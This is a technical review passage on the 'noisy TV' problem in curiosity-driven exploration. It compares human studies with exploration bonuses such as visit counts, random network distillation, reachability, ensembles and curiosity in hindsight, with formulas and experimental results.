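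This is good evidence that novelty is the best of the candidates, but not that people compute anything like $-\log p(s)$. The model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it more as a way to summarise the data than as a theory of how people think. The earlier study *Novelty is not surprise* also found that, in an environment without randomness, novelty explained people's choices better than surprise or uncertainty did. It adds that the goal probably matters, because people looking for a reward have reason to search unfamiliar places, whereas people who need to draw an accurate map would do better to seek uncertainty.

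The two experiments with random activities seem to disagree, since Ten and colleagues found that people followed learning progress, but they used different sources of randomness. The random family of monsters varied in only two features, so people soon had nothing new to look at, only new answers to guess. The random part of the other environment held 50 different pictures. Players may have returned there to see the pictures, and might have ignored a screen of static.

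The result reported by Modirshanechi and colleagues appears to contradict a long-standing belief that people are immune to the noisy-TV problem. But they point out that their players were doing something closer to switching channels, or scrolling through an endless feed of videos, than to passively watching a grey, flickering screen.

Other studies suggest that people respond to both novelty and learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences. People stayed longer where they were learning more, and when they left, both expected progress and the novelty of the new environment influenced where they went. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found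 much the same in 102 four-year-olds, who had to guess where characters were hiding. Both studies mixed noise with something learnable, so neither shows how people behave near a source of pure noise.

There is also evidence that people prefer moderate uncertainty, which should make static unattractive. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* reviews earlier work showing that adults are most curious about trivia questions when moderately unsure of the answer, and that infants and children attend most to sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex.

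### People and agents in the same game

These results are hard to compare with those for machines because the tasks differ so much. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* by putting 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of trained agent into the same game. The game was Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. The people played for up to 20 minutes and saw no score or goal. Each trained agent had a million steps, while adults averaged about 2,700 actions.

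Adults still explored further than the agents with exploration bonuses on every measure. Lidayan and colleagues found that, in both adults and children, progress in the game rose with the variety of situations they reached and with *empowerment*, which is how much a player's choice of action determines what happens next. A machine whose buttons all toss the same coin gives no empowerment, so someone seeking empowerment would have no reason to stay there.

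The link with information gain is less certain. The published study found it in adults but not reliably in children. Its preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), had reported no link in either group. All of these are correlations, so they don't establish what the players were trying to do.

Lidayan and colleagues' study in the game Crafter may have produced something like the noisy-TV problem by accident, though it was not a test of attraction to noise. Agents trained with a bonus for reaching a wide variety of states reached a smaller variety than the other trained agents, when the researchers counted only differences that matter in the game, such as what a player is carrying. The bonus was based on a more detailed description of the surroundings, in which two scenes can differ only in where the trees stand. The researchers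 suggest that the agents may have been pursuing this meaningless variation, much as an agent with a noisy television does, but they did not test the explanation.

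## Rewards for novelty: visit counts, random targets and controllable features

Researchers have tried to keep randomness from capturing exploration bonuses by counting visits, by giving the agent a deterministic prediction task, and by excluding whatever the agent cannot control from its predictions. Each method protects against only some kinds of noisy TV.

### Counting visits

Suppose a television has 10 equally likely pictures, and the agent receives the usual novelty bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th visit to a state. After 1,000 presses of the remote, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so a press yields about 0.1. The next picture is still just as unpredictable, but the bonus does not depend on predicting it. Any state with fewer than about 100 visits now yields more, so the agent has a reason to leave.

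With static, every frame is new, so every press yields a bonus of 1. The first 1,000 presses yield a total of about 186 with ten pictures and 1,000 with static. An agent that followed the bonus perfectly would spread its visits roughly evenly over all states, so in a maze with 90 other places, a television with ten pictures would take up about a tenth of its time, and one with 10,000 pictures about 99%.

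*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gives a statistical basis for the square root. The uncertainty of an estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the count stands in for reducible uncertainty. The paper also cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that an agent whose bonus falls as fast as $1/n$ explores too little to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Static breaks the link between counts and uncertainty, because each frame has a count of 1 even when there is nothing left to learn about the screen.

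Noise that covers every observation causes a different failure from capture. In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues added small random numbers to everything an agent observed in a grid world, where it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their test included NovelD, a method that gives a bonus only for states the agent has not yet seen in the current run. NovelD had done well without the noise but failed completely with it. No two observations were identical, so every step counted as a first visit. The bonus no longer distinguished new places from old ones, and no place attracted the agent more than another.

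### Pseudo-counts

In a large state space, the true count is almost always zero, even without noise. Bellemare and colleagues therefore use a density model, which gives each possible state a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a state before the agent sees it again, and $\rho'$ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If these were simple frequencies, there would be a count $\hat{N}$ and a total $\hat{n}$ such that

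$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

This $\hat{N}$ is the *pseudo-count*. If one more sighting raises a state's probability from 2% to 2.97%, its pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen it twice in 100 steps. A state the agent has never seen can also have a positive pseudo-count, because seeing similar states raises its probability.

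Bellemare and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The cars are in different positions each time it reaches the far side, so a useful count has to generalise across images. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first, then rose roughly in proportion to the number of arrivals, but remained a fraction of the true number.

The bonus for static depends on the density model. Suppose each frame has 200 black or white pixels, and the model records only how often each pixel has been white. After $n$ frames, training on one more raises the probability of each of its pixels by a factor of about $1 + 1/n$, and the probability of the whole frame by a factor of about $e^{200/n}$. The pseudo-count of an unseen frame is then about $n/200$ once $n$ is large. After 20,000 frames it is about 100, and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$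 has fallen to 0.1, which leaves the agent little incentive to keep watching static. A model that memorised whole frames would keep counting each new one as a first visit.

Generalising this way can make a new combination of familiar features earn too small a bonus. Suppose that only the left lamp was lit in 50 of 100 observations, and only the right lamp in the other 50. A model that treats the lamps separately gives "both lit" a probability of 1/4 and a pseudo-count of about 37, although the agent has never seen it. If both lamps light up only when a door opens, the agent gets little bonus for opening it.

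The density model must also learn at the right speed. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a more powerful neural network as the density model, notes that the theory requires the learning rate to decay over time. If the model instead always shifts its probabilities 1% of the way towards the latest observation, the formula gives pseudo-counts that level off at about 10 for each of ten equally likely pictures. The bonus then stays at about 0.32, so even a television with few pictures keeps rewarding the agent.

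A bonus that does fade can also mislead an agent before it has faded, as the count-based reward does in the alarm machine.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. One, the *target* $f$, receives random weights at the start and never changes. It turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers. The other, the *predictor* $\hat{f}$, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

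$$\text{bonus}(x) = \|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2.$$

The same $x$ always gives the same $f(x)$, however unlikely the picture. Burda and colleagues argue that this removes two of their four sources of prediction error: chance, because the target is fixed, and misspecification, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor can represent. If the television has ten pictures, the predictor has ten answers to learn, and the bonus from the television falls towards zero.

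The method works only because the predictor copies the target imperfectly. A perfect copy would match the target's output for every possible image, and the bonus would vanish even in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measuring its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training generalised to similar images without copying the target everywhere.

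This leaves a gap in the argument for immunity. The random order of the pictures no longer matters, but a constant supply of new pictures will stay novel unless the predictor generalises from one to the next. The digits suggest that it might, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues found that it often does not (*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2022). In a grid world, they gave the agent an otherwise useless action that replaced about half of its next observation with random numbers. Random network distillation explored well without this action and poorly with it.

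They found the same in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10. This collection has 60,000 small images, far too many for the agent to get used to quickly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the bonus stops tracking reducible uncertainty when a trap contains many new states. The agents in these two games received no task reward, so only the bonus from the game itself could draw them away from the noise.

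It is also hard to control how quickly the bonus falls with repeated visits, because that depends on how the predictor trains. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao et al., 2025) addresses this by deliberately adding noise to the target. On each visit to a state, the predictor trains on a new random number with a fixed mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ visits, its best output is the average of $n$ such numbers, and the expected squared distance between that average and $\mu$ is $\sigma^2/n$. The bonus is this squared distance, so it works as a visit counter. The agent gets no bonus for the added noise itself, because the bonus compares the prediction with $\mu$, not with the latest random number. Like other visit counters, however, it still gives a high bonus to frames that appear only once, because each of them has $n = 1$.

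### Jumping over the skull

Random network distillation can also produce odd behaviour without a source of noise. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall! too.

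They suggest that such states are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. The agent spends thousands of steps in safe corridors for every moment in the air above a skull, so the predictor sees few of those moments and its error there stays relatively high. The way they compute the bonus's value may also contribute, because future bonuses still count after a "game over". The agent therefore loses little exploration reward by dying, apart from having to start again.

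The skull differs from a noisy TV because its movements need not be random, and with enough practice the predictor should learn what those moments look like. But as with the TV, the agent keeps repeating an activity that is useless for the task. It does so here because it gains experience of the activity too slowly to use up the bonus.

### Features the agent can control

*Inverse-dynamics features* are meant to remove the noise before the forecast. One version of the agent in the television maze used them. A network learns these features by inferring the agent's action, as *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) describes. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its prediction error is the bonus.

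These features should leave out a television that plays in the background, but they should include one that the agent controls with a remote, because a change of picture then reveals that the agent pressed the button. The network computes the features of each image separately, so it can detect a change only if different pictures have different features. The forward model then can't predict the next features, because it can't predict which picture comes next.

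Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the predicted weakness in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an action that showed a random photograph captured agents with this bonus too. They also found a trap that they had not added themselves, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through a maze to rob banks, which move whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no task reward explored for a while, then repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Because Atari games are deterministic, something in the game's memory presumably fixes the banks' positions, but they are effectively random to a model that sees only the screen.

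Controllable features are also less immune to background noise in practice than in theory. Training doesn't reward them for including the noise, but it doesn't penalise them for it either. Agents can be distracted even without noise. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) removed the wall-marking gadget from the agent that had spent its time tagging walls, and it still covered less than half as much of the maze as an agent with no bonus. Videos showed it lingering near walls with varied textures, perhaps because small movements there change the view most.

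### Memory and reachability

Savinov and colleagues proposed comparing each observation with a memory of the current run instead of predicting the next observation. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that after enough presses of the remote, all the shows are in memory, so the television is no longer interesting even though the shows still appear in random order.

Looking for an exact match would not work, because the same room looks different from another angle. Savinov and colleagues train a network to judge whether two observations are within a few steps of each other, using pairs from the agent's own experience as examples. At each step, the network compares the current observation with up to 200 stored ones and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. The bonus is

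$$b = \alpha\,(\beta - C),$$

where $C$ is the 90th percentile of these scores, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\beta$ is usually 0.5. The percentile is less sensitive than the maximum to a few wrong scores. An observation that seems close to many stored ones yields a negative bonus, and one that seems far from nearly all of them yields a positive bonus and enters the memory. The memory is empty at the start of each run.

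This suggests a stronger defence than remembering the shows, because even a picture the agent has never seen is only one press away from the previous one and so should count as close. But the network has to detect that closeness from the images alone.

To test the method, Savinov and colleagues put a television in the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some versions, a special action switched it to one of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In others it showed static, either new at every step or new only when the agent asked for it. The task was to reach a goal in a maze as many times as possible, at 10 points each time. An "oracle" agent received a bonus for entering new parts of the map, based on its true position, so the pictures could not affect its bonus. These are average scores over 30 runs in the harder version of the task:

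| Bonus | No television | 3 pictures on demand | 30 pictures on demand | Background static | Static on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability | 40.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The oracle's score fell by about a third in every version with a television, presumably because the pictures make it harder to learn to navigate. Dividing by the oracle's score removes most of that effect. The reachability agent reached 75% of the oracle's score without a television and 73% with background static, so this noise hardly harmed its bonus. It reached 58% with 3 pictures on demand, 46% with 30, and 35% with static on demand. In the easier version of the task, background static again made almost no difference, while static on demand cut the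 agent's share of the oracle's score from 73% to 48%.

The agent with inverse-dynamics features scored below the agent with no bonus in every version with a television, including the one with background static that it should have ignored.

The test was easier for the reachability method in one respect, because three-quarters of the view still showed the maze and the network could learn to ignore the corner with the television. It could not do that if the noise filled the whole view.

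### Why one press can be a long way

Jiang and colleagues refined this idea by replacing the yes-or-no judgement with a distance. Their *temporal distance* from state $x$ to state $y$ is

$$d(x, y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of finding the agent in $y$ at a random future moment after starting in $x$, with near moments counting more than distant ones. The bonus is the distance from the closest state in the current run's memory. In the grid world where added noise made NovelD fail, this bonus continued to work well.

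That noise blurred the observations without hiding the state underneath. A television that fills the view is harder, and the formula shows why. In a corridor, a place $k$ steps ahead has a distance of $k \log(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ sets how much near moments count. Now suppose the agent keeps pressing a remote that shows one of $M$ equally likely pictures. The distance from one picture to another is

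$$\log\left(1 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\,M}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten pictures, this is about 0.1, the same as for a place 10 steps down the corridor. With 10,000 pictures it is 4.6, the same as for a place 460 steps away, because any particular picture takes 10,000 presses on average to come up, even though some new picture is always one press away. An exact temporal distance therefore gives a large bonus for each new picture, unless the network learns to treat them all as the same place.

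Hou and colleagues report results that fit this. They trained the method on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus remained higher for the random pairs throughout training.

### Which television captures which agent

Hou and colleagues also compared several designs on one task, driving a car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers as its observation. Adding noise reduced the share of possible positions and speeds covered from 45.5% to 28% with random network distillation, from 82% to 54% with temporal distance, and from 91% to 13% with inverse-dynamics features. Part of each loss comes from accidental freezing rather than capture, since even an agent indifferent to noise would sometimes freeze the car. The size of the drop for inverse-dynamics features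 is consistent with their having to describe whatever the agent's actions change.

The table below combines these tests with the arguments above. "Fades" means that the bonus from the television shrinks the longer the agent watches.

| Bonus | Background, few pictures | Background, endless new pictures | Remote control, few pictures | Remote control, endless new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Fades | Persists | Fades | Persists |
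| Pseudo-counts | Fades if the model's learning slows | Depends on the density model | Fades if the model's learning slows | Depends on the density model |
| Random network distillation | Fades | Depends on how well the predictor generalises | Fades | Captured agents in tests |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Ignored in theory | Ignored in theory, but harmful in one test | Persists | Persists, and captured agents in tests |
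| Reachability | Fades | Hardly affected in a test | Weakened in a test | Weakened most |
| Temporal distance | Fades | Robust to mild noise | Fades | Persists unless the network groups the pictures |

A combination of methods may do better in the last column, which is the hardest for every design. E3B, which Jiang and colleagues also tested, applies something like a visit count to inverse-dynamics features. If every state had its own feature, the bonus would be about $1/N$ after $N$ visits. With $d$ shared features, a new picture is mostly a new mixture of old ones, and for random pictures the average bonus falls to about $d/n$ after $n$ presses. With 500 features, 10,000 presses would reduce it to about 0.05 if the features stayed fixed and the memory lasted that long. In practice, the memory lasts only one run, and Jiang and colleagues tested E3B with noise on every observation, not with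 a remote control. E3B also shares the weakness of the model with the two lamps, because a new place made up of familiar features looks familiar.

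## Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Visit counts and random network distillation avoid the randomness in the next observation by not predicting it. Three other methods do predict it, but try to reward only the part of the prediction error that learning could remove. Aleatoric mapping agents estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. Ensembles compare the predictions of several models, and curiosity in hindsight infers after each step what chance contributed to the outcome.

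### Forecasting the size of the error

An agent can't predict a coin toss, but it can learn how wrong its prediction will usually be. Mavor-Parker and colleagues use this in their *aleatoric mapping agent*. For each number in the next observation $s'$, the agent's network forecasts both an average $\hat{\mu}$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$. The bonus is the squared error minus the forecast variance:

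$$\text{bonus} = \|s' - \hat{\mu}\|^2 - \eta \sum_i \hat{\sigma}_i^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets how heavily the variance counts.

If a fair coin is scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the best forecast is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. The variance is also 0.25, so subtracting it with $\eta = 1$ leaves a bonus of zero. But if the variance estimate is 20% too low, the agent subtracts only 0.20, and every toss yields a bonus of 0.05 forever. A screen of 200 such pixels would yield 10 per frame. If the estimate is 20% too high, the bonus is negative and the agent has a reason to avoid the coin.

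The agent never observes the true variance. Its network learns both forecasts by minimising a loss, which for a single number is

$$L = \frac{(s' - \hat{\mu})^2}{\hat{\sigma}^2} + \lambda \log \hat{\sigma}^2.$$

A higher variance forecast reduces the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the loss only where errors stay large. Once the network has learned the true average of an outcome with variance $\sigma^2$, the loss is lowest at $\hat{\sigma}^2 = \sigma^2/\lambda$. The average bonus from the noise is then

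$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{\eta}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is zero if $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are equal.

The same loss can also remove too much, because it fits the variance forecast to all errors, including those that come from ignorance. If the forecast average is off by $b$, the best variance forecast at $\lambda = 1$ is $\sigma^2 + b^2$, and the bonus is zero although the agent still has something to learn. On the machine with ten wired buttons, a network that forecasts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25 for every button produces no bonus, just as it would for the coin. The method therefore depends on the variance forecast being too low in unfamiliar places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction is not guaranteed to remove only noise, and that variance estimates may be unreliable far from the training data.

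### How well the subtraction works

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the idea on the fixed and random pairs of handwritten digits. A network that learned from squared error alone kept producing a much larger bonus for the random pairs. When the network also forecast the variance, the two bonuses became equal.

In grid worlds with four and six rooms, the action that scrambled half the observation hardly affected aleatoric mapping agents, while agents rewarded for plain squared error visited far fewer places. Aleatoric mapping agents also did better than agents with inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation or an ensemble when shown the random photographs in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. When random pixels replaced the photographs in Mario, every bonus except theirs failed badly.

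Without a television, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than the new agents in these two games. The subtraction is probably not the cause, because plain squared error on raw pixels, which the new agents also predict, did about as well as the new agents. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also combined the subtraction with inverse-dynamics features in Bank Heist, and that agent no longer got stuck driving in and out of the maze. The version that predicted pixels was more erratic. One of its five runs stopped exploring, while two explored well and two extremely well, helped by robbing no banks so that the police never gave chase.

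Results depend on the settings, roughly as the formula for the leftover bonus implies. These are the greatest distances that agents reached in Mario:

| $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | Expected bonus from noise | Distance without television | Distance with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | $-19\sigma^2$ | 598 | 641 |
| 2 | 1 | $-\sigma^2$ | 616 | 715 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $0.5\sigma^2$ | 568 | 516 |
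| 2 | 10 | $0.8\sigma^2$ | 1,092 | 451 |

The television reduced the distance only in the two rows where noise should still produce a bonus. The increases in the other rows are probably due to chance. The last row is closest to plain prediction error, and it has both the best result without noise and the worst result with it.

The formula did not hold in the grid world. With $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, where the noise should cancel exactly, the agent found 85 new states without the noise and only 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the network tended to underestimate the variance there because the observations were sparse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. In theory, that setting makes the network overestimate the noise tenfold. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set negative bonuses to zero to compensate for overestimates. A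 designer who doesn't know what noise an agent will meet has no obvious way to choose such a setting.

### Models that disagree

An agent can avoid estimating the noise by training several models on its experience and rewarding the spread among their forecasts. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use five models. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own random resample of what the agent has observed. For $k$ models, with $f_i(x, a)$ as the forecast of model $i$ and $\bar{f}(x, a)$ as the average forecast,

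$$\text{bonus} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| f_i(x, a) - \bar{f}(x, a) \right\|^2.$$

The idea comes from "query by committee", a method for choosing which examples to label when labels are expensive. The formula does not contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the bonus for an action before taking it.

In an unfamiliar place, the models have little data in common and their forecasts differ. In front of the coin, each model minimises its squared error by forecasting the average of the tosses it has trained on. These averages all approach 0.5, so the models' forecasts converge, although each is still wrong about every toss.

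The agreement takes time. An average of $n$ outcomes, each with variance $\sigma^2$, itself has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the spread after $n$ visits is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the coin, the spread is 0.0025 after 100 tosses. For static with 200 black or white pixels, the total variance is 50, and the spread is 0.05 after 1,000 frames, while the squared error is still 50. On the machine with wired buttons, pressing a button once could be enough for all the models to agree about it. Noise therefore keeps attracting the agent after it has learned everything nearby that can be learned exactly, and noisier sources attract it for longer. The spread falls to 0.01 after 25 tosses of the coin, but a source with a variance of 25 needs 2,500 visits to reach the same level.

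Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance in the size of the models' errors instead of the variance of their forecasts, and this agent did much worse in Atari games. If the outcome is 0.5, two models that forecast 0 and 1 disagree completely, but their errors are the same size, so this reward is zero.

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, compare entire probability distributions. If model $i$ gives the next observation the distribution $q_i$ and $H$ is the entropy, then

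$$\text{bonus} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(q_i).$$

If two models both assign red and green a probability of 1/2, their average forecast and their individual forecasts all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus is zero. If one model assigns all its probability to red and the other to green, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit but the individual forecasts have none, so the bonus is 1 bit. The bonus also detects disagreement between models that the variance of their mean predictions misses. For example, if one model predicts a steady grey pixel and another predicts black or white with equal probability, their means are the same, but the bonus is positive because their distributions differ.

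Subtracting the second term removes the noise. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with an ensemble that learns a curve from noisy points. If the noise is the same everywhere, the first term, the entropy of the combined forecast, is highest where the ensemble lacks data, so it is a reasonable guide by itself. If the noise varies, that entropy reflects both noise and a lack of data, but the difference between the two terms, which measures expected information gain, still identifies the gaps in the data.

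### Where disagreement persists

Ensembles do well when the noise is simple. In the digit test, Pathak and colleagues found that disagreement fell almost to zero for both kinds of pair. In a copy of the maze with a remote-controlled television, their agent did better than one with a prediction-error bonus, while the two did about equally well without the television. Shyam and colleagues tested their agent on a chain of 50 states that random movement was unlikely to cover fully. When they turned the state at one end into a source of randomness, the agent explored more slowly but still covered the chain.

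More recent grid-world tests gave similar results. In *CIG* (2026), methods without an ensemble almost never completed three tasks near a noisy television, while two methods with ensembles kept succeeding throughout training. CIG, one of the two, combines its ensemble's disagreement with an estimate of the noise, which it computes from the errors of the ensemble's average forecast.

Ensembles have more trouble with noise that fills the screen with new images. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that ensembles coped with the noise in their grid world but not with random photographs in Mario and Space Invaders. In Mario, the ensembles did considerably worse still with random pixels. As with random network distillation, the trouble seems to be the number of new states in the trap. The formula $\sigma^2/n$ assumes that the agent faces the same situation $n$ times, but when a new photograph replaces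 the game's picture, the models have to predict the next frame from an image they have never seen. Unless they generalise from one photograph to another, $n$ effectively starts again each time and their disagreement does not fade.

The way a network trains can also keep the spread from shrinking to zero. If each new outcome always moves a forecast 1% of the way towards it, the forecast depends mainly on the last few hundred outcomes, and its variance levels off at about $0.005\sigma^2$. This is small, but a noisy enough source could still outweigh whatever else remains to be learned.

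Ensembles also have an advantage when a process isn't random but is too complicated for the models to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, whose individual positions are extremely hard to predict. A prediction-error bonus would keep the robot playing with them. If all the models in an ensemble converge on the same poor prediction, their disagreement disappears and the robot moves on.

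Ensembles also take more memory and computation. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists 26.47 million parameters for the ensemble in its comparison and 2.65 million for a single dynamics model. Using fewer models saves computation but makes the spread of their forecasts less reliable. When each model forecasts a single number, a variance estimated from five forecasts is typically off by about 70%, and one from 32 forecasts by about 25%. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), which proposes a rival method, finds that the method of Shyam and colleagues falls well behind as the ensemble shrinks.

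### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) also note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the models in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs too early, so the bonus disappears while there is still something to learn. Their method instead uses a single model of the environment and gives it extra information after the event.

They explain the idea with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed something from 1 to 5. Given that fact, the loss is obvious, but only someone who knows the rules can make the inference or use it. The method therefore measures how well the agent can explain an outcome in hindsight, rather than how well it predicted it.

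After each step, a network called the generator receives the situation $x$, the action $a$ and the outcome $x'$, and produces a summary $z$. A second network, the reconstructor $f$, tries to reproduce the outcome from $x$, $a$ and $z$. The main part of the bonus is its error,

$$\|x' - f(x, a, z)\|^2.$$

If the television has eight channels, $z$ can record which one came up. The reconstructor still has to learn what each channel looks like, but after that the error is zero and the agent has no reason to press the remote again.

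Without a further constraint, the generator could simply copy the whole outcome into $z$. The reconstructor would then be right everywhere, and the agent would receive no bonus even in places it had never visited. Jarrett and colleagues therefore require $z$ to be independent of the situation and the action, and penalise the generator by

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid x, a)}{p(z)},$$

which is zero on average only if knowing $x$ and $a$ does not help to predict $z$.

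The two machines with lamps show why this keeps learnable facts out of the summary. On the machine that tosses a coin, $z$ can contain the colour of the lamp without penalty, because the colour does not depend on anything the agent could have known. Suppose the other machine has five buttons wired to red and five to green. If $z$ contained the colour, anyone who knew the button could predict $z$, and the penalty would be 1 bit. To avoid the penalty, the generator has to leave out the colour, so the reconstructor must learn the wiring from experience. Its errors produce a bonus until it does.

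This rule can hold even for a TV with a remote control, where there is a new channel to record only after a press. The generator produces a random channel number whether or not the agent presses the remote, and the reconstructor ignores the number if there was no press. The summary therefore has the same distribution whatever the agent does. Jarrett and colleagues rely on a mathematical result that any environment's randomness can be rewritten in this form.

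They also prove that, if the networks can represent the true process and training finds the best solution, the error and the penalty together fall to zero wherever the agent goes. With a suitable weight on the error, the total is at least the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward but could not compute. In the experiments, however, the agents received only the error as their bonus, because the penalty stayed close to zero throughout training.

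### Hindsight in practice

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a DeepMind agent that receives a bonus for errors in forecasting learned features of future observations. In a small maze where one action covered the agent's view with random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly. The hindsight agent explored as well as it did without the noise, while random network distillation did much worse than it did without the noise.

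The results in Montezuma's Revenge were similar. With sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions the two did about equally well, so hindsight seems to do little harm when there is no noise to remove. Each of these comparisons used three runs. In a wider test on ten difficult Atari games with sticky actions, the hindsight agent did better in most of them, but each game had only one run.

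In practice, the separation is imperfect in both directions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reconstruction error became very small but did not reach zero, so the summary did not capture all the noise. Jarrett and colleagues point out that the remaining error is harmless if it is spread evenly, but can trap the agent if it is concentrated around particular objects. They also found that the summary leaked some information about the situation. Even a small leak can matter in this game because the room number alone determines much of what the agent sees.

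The size of the summary affects both problems. A summary that is too small can't hold all the noise, and a very large one may be hard to train to stay independent of the situation and the action. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers in every environment without tuning the size.

A third network, the critic, estimates the penalty by learning to pick out the summary that belongs to a given situation and action from a set of 32. The formula caps the critic's score at $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits, so the generator receives no extra penalty for a summary that leaks more than that.

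A weak critic can also let the generator treat something learnable as noise. Suppose every press moves the television three channels ahead. If neither the reconstructor nor the critic can take the current channel into account, the generator can put the next channel into $z$ without a penalty, and the bonus disappears. This helps an agent that could never learn the rule, but an agent that would have learned it with a little more training loses its reason to continue.

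### Telling noise from ignorance early in training

Even if noise and ignorance can be separated in principle, which some researchers dispute, an agent needs data to separate them. For Gaussian noise, a variance estimated from $n$ observations typically has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 20% after 50 observations and 2% after 5,000. An agent that chooses the largest bonus will also tend to pick the source whose noise it most underestimates.

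Hou and colleagues measured the delay in their version of the digit test. The aleatoric mapping bonus took about 400 training steps to approach zero for both kinds of pair. Until then, it differed between fixed and random pairs in a way that would have drawn an agent towards noise. Their own bonus, which rewards learning progress, was similar for both kinds from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps.

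This supports their objection that noise dominates early exploration, but the test involved no agent that could choose what to observe. An agent drawn to noise collects more data about that noise, which should improve its variance estimate and eventually lead it to explore elsewhere. The early mistake then delays the agent instead of trapping it permanently, although the delay may recur with every new kind of noise it meets. Curiosity in hindsight seems to have had such a delay in the maze. When random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, the agent took slightly longer to adapt but then explored just as well.

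In the driving task from Hou and colleagues, the agent does choose. Noise reduced the coverage of aleatoric mapping agents from 33% to 13%. However, even without noise, their coverage was the lowest of any method, so the subtraction or its settings probably caused problems apart from any attraction to randomness.

Ensembles did much better, with 91% coverage without noise and 61% with it. The learning-progress bonus fell only from 76% to 67%, the smallest loss of any method. But it led ensembles by 6 percentage points in the noisy version, and its results varied by about 15 points between the five runs. On this task, the evidence that ensembles lose a lot to noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that learning progress explores better with noise.

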